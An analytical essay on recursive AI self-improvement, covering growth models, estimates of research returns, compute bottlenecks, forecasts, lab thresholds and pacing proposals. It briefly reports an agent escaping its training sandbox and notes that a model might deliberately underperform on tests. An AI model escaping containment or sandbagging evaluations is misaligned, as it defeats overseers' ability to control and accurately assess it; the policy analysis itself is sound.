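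Take λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of three months. With r = 1.2, β is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. After one doubling, the larger AI workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 and the harder ideas multiply it by 0.71. Together they multiply it by 1.07, so the next doubling takes 2.8 months, or 0.933 times as long. Ten doublings take

3 × (1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … + 0.933⁹) ≈ 22 months.

With r = 0.7, β is 0.86. Harder ideas now multiply the growth rate by 0.55 after each doubling, which outweighs the larger workforce, and each doubling takes 1.195 times as long as the last:

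3 × (1 + 1.195 + 1.195² + … + 1.195⁹) ≈ 76 months.

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0 months | 3 months | 3.0 months |
| 2nd | 2.8 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 5th | 2.3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| 10th | 1.6 | 3 | 14.9 |
| All ten | 22 | 30 | 76 |

Even with r = 0.7, progress is fast at first. Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling every eight months for language models. At that pace, six doublings take four years. In the r = 0.7 column they take 29 months, and the seventh is the first to take longer than eight months. So a process that fizzles out could still make software 64 times as efficient in under two and a half years.

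With r = 1.2, every ten doublings take half as long as the ten before. The first ten take 22.4 months, the next ten 11.2, and the ten after that 5.6. The total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings there are, so under the formula A becomes infinite within that time.

Software efficiency can't become infinite, and the formula stops making sense well before the 45 months are up. The 66th doubling would take one day. When it began, software would already be about 4 × 10¹⁹ times as efficient as at the start, and a model like GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, would take about 500,000. Reading the training text once takes far more than that. λ and β can't stay constant throughout, so the formula breaks down before it reaches infinity. It is more useful for the first several doublings, where it at least gives the direction.

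### Estimates of r

If software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and colleagues' doubling time of eight months means that software doubles 1.5 times a year. Research effort, measured by staff at the leading laboratories, has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT, or 1.24 doublings. That gives r = 1.5/1.24, or about 1.2.

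Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known case for an r above one in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. They divided the doubling rates of software in several domains by the growth of research inputs and got values from 1 to 4. They also argued that efficiency figures understate progress, because AI systems learn to do new things as well as getting cheaper to run.

Other researchers have used the same approach on particular kinds of software. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), and Erdil and colleagues (2024) used chess programs. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, covered several domains, including language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected the results:

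| Estimate | Software | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the central values are above one, which gives some support to Eth and Davidson. But nobody has good data on what laboratories put into research, which weakens all the estimates. If research effort includes chips for experiments as well as staff, and the total has tripled every year, the r of 1.2 calculated above falls to 0.95, below the threshold of one.

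A reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper complained that people would "mistake the formality of the presentation" for evidence. The complaint seems fair for all the figures in the table. They show little more than that an r above one is quite possible.

### Harder ideas and slow science

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues gave the classic evidence for diminishing returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Bloom and his colleagues found similar declines in research productivity in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole.

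This shows only that β is above zero, which doesn't rule out self-improvement that accelerates. Over those 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was around five. If better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers, progress would have sped up enormously. For the American economy as a whole, the same study implies an r of about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the model predicts that this kind of feedback would make progress speed up in chips and slow down in the wider economy.

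François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, made a broader objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argues that a mind is good at the kinds of problem its body, upbringing and culture have prepared it for, and that most human ability is stored outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. On this view, a machine can't become vastly more capable just by redesigning itself.

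AlphaZero fits this description because it learned only board games. But a language model starts with much of what civilisation has written down, and an agent in a laboratory also has computers on which to test its ideas. Its most likely constraint is a shortage of chips for experiments, which is a narrower objection that researchers can try to measure.

Chollet also points out that science already improves itself. Discoveries lead to better instruments, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but he judges that progress has been roughly linear, and that physics advanced no more from 1950 to 2000 than from 1900 to 1950.

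Whether progress looks linear depends largely on the scale used to measure it. Chip density grew exponentially during the same decades. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by roughly equal steps each time compute multiplies, which is the pattern Chollet describes, yet those steps led from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The supply of scientists also had a limit that AI may not have, because better instruments never produced more scientists, and each new scientist took about 25 years to raise and educate. Chollet's history is still a good reason to expect bottlenecks, because science has hit so many.

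### Better researchers or more of them

The simple model treats all researchers as interchangeable. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work each chip does on those tasks.

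Software progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its share of the work almost instantly, and progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same number of AI workers has to cover more and more tasks.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon and assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon. In METR's own task set, long tasks thin out in a regular way, and on that pattern each doubling of the horizon automates

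1 − 2^(−1.31) ≈ 60%

of the work that people still do. If people did half of the research, they would do 20% of it after one doubling and 8% after two. Part of the growth in horizons comes from larger training runs, so Tadepalli credits only 46% of it to software.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

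Both were above one in 49% of 200,000 random draws from the plausible values. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the draws reflect only how widely the published evidence varies.

The capability figure looks too high, because METR's 96 self-contained tasks provide little evidence about how much of AI research consists of projects that last months. But efficiency was weaker than capability in 80% of the draws, so the overall result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Published estimates of that rate range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for research inputs, these rates give returns of 0.5 and 2.7, respectively.

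### Multiplying the links

All research doesn't have to be automatic for gains to compound. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe AI development as a network of links and give each link an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Two loops matter most:

- Better software changes how hard the next improvement is. In the notation above, the strength of this loop is 1 − β.
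- Better software makes AI more capable, which adds to research, which makes software better still.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose software that is 1% better makes AI 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up improvements by 0.5%. The capability loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If β is 0.5, the other loop adds 0.5. The total is 0.9, so growth slows down, since the total must exceed one for growth to speed up.

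Cunningham and colleagues do not accept I. J. Good's argument that an intelligence explosion is certain, because the total could still be below one even if AI did every research task.

To compare the condition with data, they rewrite it as a product of three numbers:

returns to research × extra research per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last number is about 6.5, the number of points the ECI rises when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each ECI point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

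The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9% per point. The product is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. To reach 1, staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

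Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. As evidence, they say the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI also said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

The first half of that conclusion could easily be wrong. The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they acknowledge, and a lower one would put the product even further below one. But their 9% is an average. If the whole gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent rate was 0.173 per point and the product was 1.13. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns to research are 2.1 and the product is 1.18. Nobody outside the laboratories can currently rule out either possibility.

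The product might also not stay above one. By Amdahl's law, AI that speeds up only some parts of training is soon held back by the rest. There is also a limit to how much some parts can improve. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't get more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the next obstacle.

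The self-improvement loop could run on a narrow set of skills. An AI system could keep getting better at optimising training code without getting better at running a company, in which case general capability would lag behind the acceleration in software.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

The speed of progress says surprisingly little about whether it compounds. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this point with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use:

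R = χ × a / h

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing and training, and h is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. (Burtsev writes σ for h.) Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 30%, half of that gain reaches the next system, and further progress gets 20% harder. R is then 0.5 × 0.30/0.20 = 0.75, and the effect of the improvement fades over successive cycles. If 80% of the gain reaches the next system instead, R is 1.2 and the effect grows.

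The formula doesn't include the number of chips or researchers. Doubling both speeds up progress, but it also makes ideas get harder to find sooner. A rich laboratory can therefore progress very fast with an R of 0.75, while a small one with an R of 1.1 may look ordinary for a long time. Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration is therefore compatible with an R above or below one.

The cycle time limits how fast amplification can go. However much research a laboratory does, the effect of an improvement can't grow faster than

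ln R / cycle time.

With R = 1.2 and a four-month cycle, the effect grows 4.6% a month, so it takes at least 15 months to double. Adding researchers can't reduce the doubling time unless they shorten the cycle.

Burtsev also shows how self-amplification can end on its own. In one version of the model, capability x approaches a limit of 1 and difficulty is h = 2/(1 − x). If χ × a stays at 5, R starts at 2.5, falls to 1.25 halfway to the limit, and drops below 1 once x passes 0.6. A new kind of architecture could move the limit and restart the process.

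Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories produces 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory alone would have an R of 0.7 and its gains would die away, but together they have an R of 1.1, so their gains compound. An assessment of a single company, like METR's of Anthropic, could miss this effect.

### When experiments need chips

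The most serious objection to rapid self-improvement is that AI systems that do research still need chips to test their ideas. If better software makes it possible to run a hundred times as many of these systems but no more experiments, most of them may have nothing useful to do.

How bad this would be depends on the elasticity of substitution, the σ that Kwa used for code and other work, applied here to research labour and compute. Below 1, extra labour helps only up to a ceiling, and from 1 upwards there is no ceiling. The table shows how much total research effort rises when compute stays fixed, if labour and compute start out equally important:

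| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.89 | 2.9× | 7.2× | 273× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | No ceiling |

With σ = 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by 100 yields hardly more progress than multiplying it by 10. With σ = 0.89, progress also has a ceiling, but it is so high that other limits would probably matter first.

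Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent money between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price of compute halves, a company that minimises its costs multiplies its compute per employee by 2^σ, which is 6 for σ = 2.58, 1.4 for σ = 0.5 and 1 (no change) for σ = 0.

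The companies bought much more compute per employee, and Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which would make the objection fairly weak. But the models also grew, and an experiment at close to full size needs ten times the compute when the best model is ten times as large. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would be the worst case for self-improvement.

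Neither estimate is very reliable. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies and involve a good deal of guesswork about wages and chips. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. On that assumption, a company can always run the same number of full-size experiments, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

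One reply to the objection is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method trains the same model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Whitfill accepted that this would change the first estimate, because compute had been getting cheaper faster than chips had. With efficiency doubling every eight months, he got a σ of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10.

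The growth model shows how much this reply matters. In the r = 1.2 example, ten doublings took 22 months because research effort rose in proportion to A. If the number of experiments is fixed and σ = 1, effort rises only with the square root of A. Each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last, and ten doublings take 60 months. If better software supplies more experiments as well as more researchers, effort again rises in proportion to A, and ten doublings take 22 months.

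This works only if experiments can stay the same size. A laboratory that uses all the compute it saves to train a larger model, and then has to test its ideas at that larger scale, never gets to run more experiments. So the compute objection depends heavily on how well small experiments predict results in large models. Muon's benefit turned out to be smaller in large models than small experiments suggested, while the transformer's was far larger.

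Another reply is that better researchers get more out of each experiment. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than inputs can replace each other in the fields economists usually study. Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used compute more efficiently than the best human experts, which supports this argument, though the agents in InnovationEval wasted some of their compute on near-identical reruns.

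AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour. The overall estimate was still that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. That is compatible with a σ somewhat below one, where extra labour helps a lot at first and less later.

A laboratory could settle much of this by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and compute, and using AI labour to keep the cost down. If ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips got 4.6 times as much done, compute would be a weak constraint for now. If they got only 1.8 times as much done, adding more AI researchers would achieve almost nothing.

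## How long each loop takes and how long people take to decide

Even if AI did all the research, a laboratory would still have to train the new models and get chips to run them on. These steps take very different amounts of time.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Pretraining a frontier model | 2 to 4 months |
| Further training and testing | Weeks to 7 months |
| Designing an advanced chip | 1 to 3 years |
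| Manufacturing it | 5 to 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 4 months to 3 years |
| Building a chip factory | 2 to 4 years |

In 2024, DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3 in about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest American runs take three or four months. Testing can take longer than training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. Companies now release models much more often, partly by updating the same base model several times.

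Google designed, built and installed its first TPU in 15 months, which was fast for a new chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, says manufacturing a chip takes up to 26 weeks, most of which is spent processing wafers in the factory. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI got a data centre with 100,000 chips running in 122 days, but it used an empty factory building in Memphis instead of constructing a new one. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

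### Software, chip design and chip production

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill sort these delays into three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and data for training AI. In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips. The software loop is the fastest because a new algorithm can go into the next training run. Outsiders would find chip production much easier to notice because it involves suppliers in many countries, while the software loop could run inside a single company.

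Faster design shortens the chip loop, but the chips still have to be made and installed. Suppose designing a chip takes 24 months, making it 6 and installing it 3. If AI cut the design time to one month, the whole process would take 10 months instead of 33.

The best-known attempt to automate chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which the company described in *Nature* in 2021. It decides where to put a chip's large blocks, such as its memory. Blocks that exchange a lot of data should be close together, but if they are too close, there is no room for the wires. AlphaChip places one block at a time, and reinforcement learning rewards it for finished layouts with short, uncrowded wires. Google reported that in under six hours, AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better than those that took engineers months.

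Other researchers disputed this. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues in San Diego rebuilt the method and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, often did better. Google replied that Kahng's team had skipped AlphaChip's pretraining on earlier layouts, used far less compute and stopped training too early. *Nature* investigated Google's paper, decided not to retract it and published an addendum. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs, so they are good enough for real chips. Whether AlphaChip beats the best alternative is much less clear, because outsiders can't run both on Google's designs.

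OpenAI has reported newer results, with an improvement of up to about 14% in power, performance and area, the usual measures of a chip design, according to *递归自我改进* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网). If all of that became extra computation, it would be worth about six weeks of algorithmic progress, since better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months. The chip would also take months to reach a data centre. For the next year or two, AI will therefore speed itself up mainly through software, running on chips that people have already designed or ordered.

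### Forecasts and the assumptions behind them

The shortest recent forecast relies entirely on software. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled and works out how much faster the researchers must have become.

Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose algorithms supplied a share s of the old progress. If total progress doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve

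1 + 1/s

times as fast as before. That is 2.5 times if algorithms supplied two thirds of the old progress, and 3 times if they supplied half. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. She then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally. With the same compute, researchers must speed up by the square of that number, which is 4 to 9 times. Ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so she guesses that the figure is now about 10. Anthropic's staff put it at 12 in their informal polls.

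She writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) within a year.

By the same arithmetic, algorithms would have to improve 1 + 3/s times as fast, or 5.5 to 7 times, to reach four times the old pace. Researchers would then have to work 30 to 49 times as fast as they did without AI, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Whether better models can help that much depends on the returns to research, and published estimates of those returns fall on both sides of the threshold.

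Other forecasts give very different dates:

| Forecast | Made | Prediction | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's extrapolation | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | Each speed-up brings about a larger one |
| The scenario *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Automated researchers make rapid progress despite limited compute |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About ten years until agents can work like employees | Weaknesses such as poor memory take years to fix |
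| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* | April 2025 | Transformation over decades | Organisations adopt new technology slowly |

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has since replaced the scenario's forecast with a mathematical model. The December 2025 version extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would automate coding, then estimated how fast AI's research judgment would improve. Its date for the automation of coding was years later than the scenario's. Cotra thinks METR's findings imply much shorter timelines than most outside forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, have projected.

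Both sceptical forecasts predate those findings, and Karpathy's looks harder to defend after the progress of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is less affected because it is mostly about how fast the world outside the laboratories changes.

The disagreement is hard to settle with evidence. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop with people from AI companies, government and academia. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that each side could explain away evidence that seemed to count against it. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic sees a limit to its intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress sees software that engineers will soon improve. When AI automates more tasks, a sceptic can reply that the remaining ones are harder to describe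 and check.

Some participants also argued that an AI that automates AI research may still need new data, or slow trial and error, before it is good at medicine or manufacturing. Governments would then have some time between the automation of an AI laboratory and large effects elsewhere.

### How quickly people have decided

A laboratory can act within weeks. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped the sandbox it was training in.

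METR needed eleven weeks to assess Anthropic, but laws take far longer. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply 52 months later, in August 2025. If a new generation of models takes four months, about 13 generations fit in that time. The Commission had barely considered general-purpose models, and its original proposal had no rules for them. ChatGPT came out while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to write those rules.

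International agreements can be slower still. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing in Geneva, on 21 November 2026, to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts now have two years to draft a text, which may not be binding. Governments can move faster, but only if they recognise an emergency.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which the company can reach in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains, is to observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year. "Normal" means both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it ever sustained without such help. AI must also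 plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The word "expects" matters because a benchmark can show faster progress only after somebody has done the research and trained the model. When Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

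On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not seem to meet it. The statements are compatible because the report assessed a single model, while the statement to investors was about where the company's research is heading. Outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the decision because Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's report. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed the threshold, so in her view no forecast was needed.

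Meeting the threshold does not stop development. Anthropic plans to record its critical AI development work and use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans more security research, regular alignment tests and public risk reports. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

This seems weak for a threshold the policy describes as dramatic acceleration. It has still been useful as a warning, because it made the company take a public position before the evidence was conclusive.

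### Limits on capability

OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on limits in advance. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, and thinks the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

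Pretraining loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan sees two other drawbacks in basing such a limit on it. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), companies can change the measured loss by adjusting how they train or test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A limit on loss could also badly misjudge capability. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876 and scores 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 has a higher loss, about 0.902, and scores 149. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

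Combining loss with a capability index would fix that case, but it would not help if a model deliberately does worse on tests or a company chooses which tests count.

### Waiting periods and compute caps

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models.

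Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports a 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model.

Burtsev's bound on self-amplification limits how much such a wait could slow the process. In the earlier example with a four-month cycle, the effect of an improvement took at least 15 months to double. A 75-day wait would lengthen every cycle to six and a half months and raise that minimum to 25 months, while a 14-day wait would raise it only to about 17 months.

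The real effect is probably smaller, because research continues with the older model during the wait. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project's model for two milestones: full automation of AI research, and AI that can do nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
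|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The later milestone is delayed more, presumably because AI is doing more of the research by then, so using an older model slows progress more. In the model, the six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because researchers keep working and can put their improvements into the run when it starts. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

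The estimates for the longer wait also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by making many small updates, like the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

Lifland would prefer to cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. A regulator could count chips more easily than it could judge whether safeguards are adequate, but it would have to decide which work to count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition meant to hold up even if companies relabel their work. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work against the cap than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest rule would count everything a company does, but it would also restrict safety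 research and public access to models.

Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The autonomous weapons talks are a bad sign for that plan, but a few countries with large data centres might agree faster than a UN conference.

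### What governments would need to see

Each of these measures requires information that companies mostly don't have to disclose. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* of 30 November that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards.

Toner and colleagues recommend tracking several kinds of evidence, because none is reliable alone. Benchmarks can give early warning but leave out messy work. Records from inside companies describe real research, but often arrive late. The most useful of these records would include:

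- the size and difficulty of the tasks that researchers give to AI, and how often people step in
- how much less compute new methods need to reach the same result
- how far the models used inside a company are ahead of its public ones
- how the company divides its spending between staff, AI agents and compute for experiments.

If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a government that tests only released models starts testing three months late. Toner and colleagues also point out that the EU AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

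Anthropic has begun to publish some of this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

Voluntary reports let companies choose what to reveal. But some workshop participants with government experience said that companies already share useful information informally, and that mandatory reporting with strict rules could give their lawyers more say over what they disclose. Toner and colleagues suggest detailed private reports to governments, less detailed public ones, and legal protection for employees who reveal serious dangers even when no law has been broken. That looks like a sensible compromise,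 especially while nobody knows which indicators will prove most useful.

### From one annual review to the next

Suppose a regulator reviews a laboratory once a year, starting on 1 January, and each review takes eleven weeks, like METR's assessment. The laboratory's best model begins the year with a capability score of 180. At the old pace, the top score would rise by 15 points a year, and at double that pace it rises by 30. In the last column, the pace starts at 30 points a year and rises smoothly to 60 by the end of the year.

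| Date | Old pace | Doubled pace | Doubled and still accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, review starts | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 19 March, report is ready | 183 | 186 | 187 |
| 1 July | 187 | 195 | 198 |
| 31 December, next review | 195 | 210 | 223 |

At the doubled pace, the model reaches the score that the regulator expected in December by July, so a safeguard planned for the end of the year is six months late. In March, the regulator also can't tell whether progress is still accelerating, because the last two columns differ by only one point, well within the error of such an index. By the next review, they differ by 13 points.

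The regulator could instead start a review whenever the score rises by 10 points. At the old pace that happens every eight months, and at the doubled pace every four. If progress keeps accelerating, the first 10-point rise takes 3.6 months and the next three take 3.0, 2.5 and 2.2 months. An eleven-week review takes about 2.5 months, so by the end of the year each review would still be under way when the next was due.
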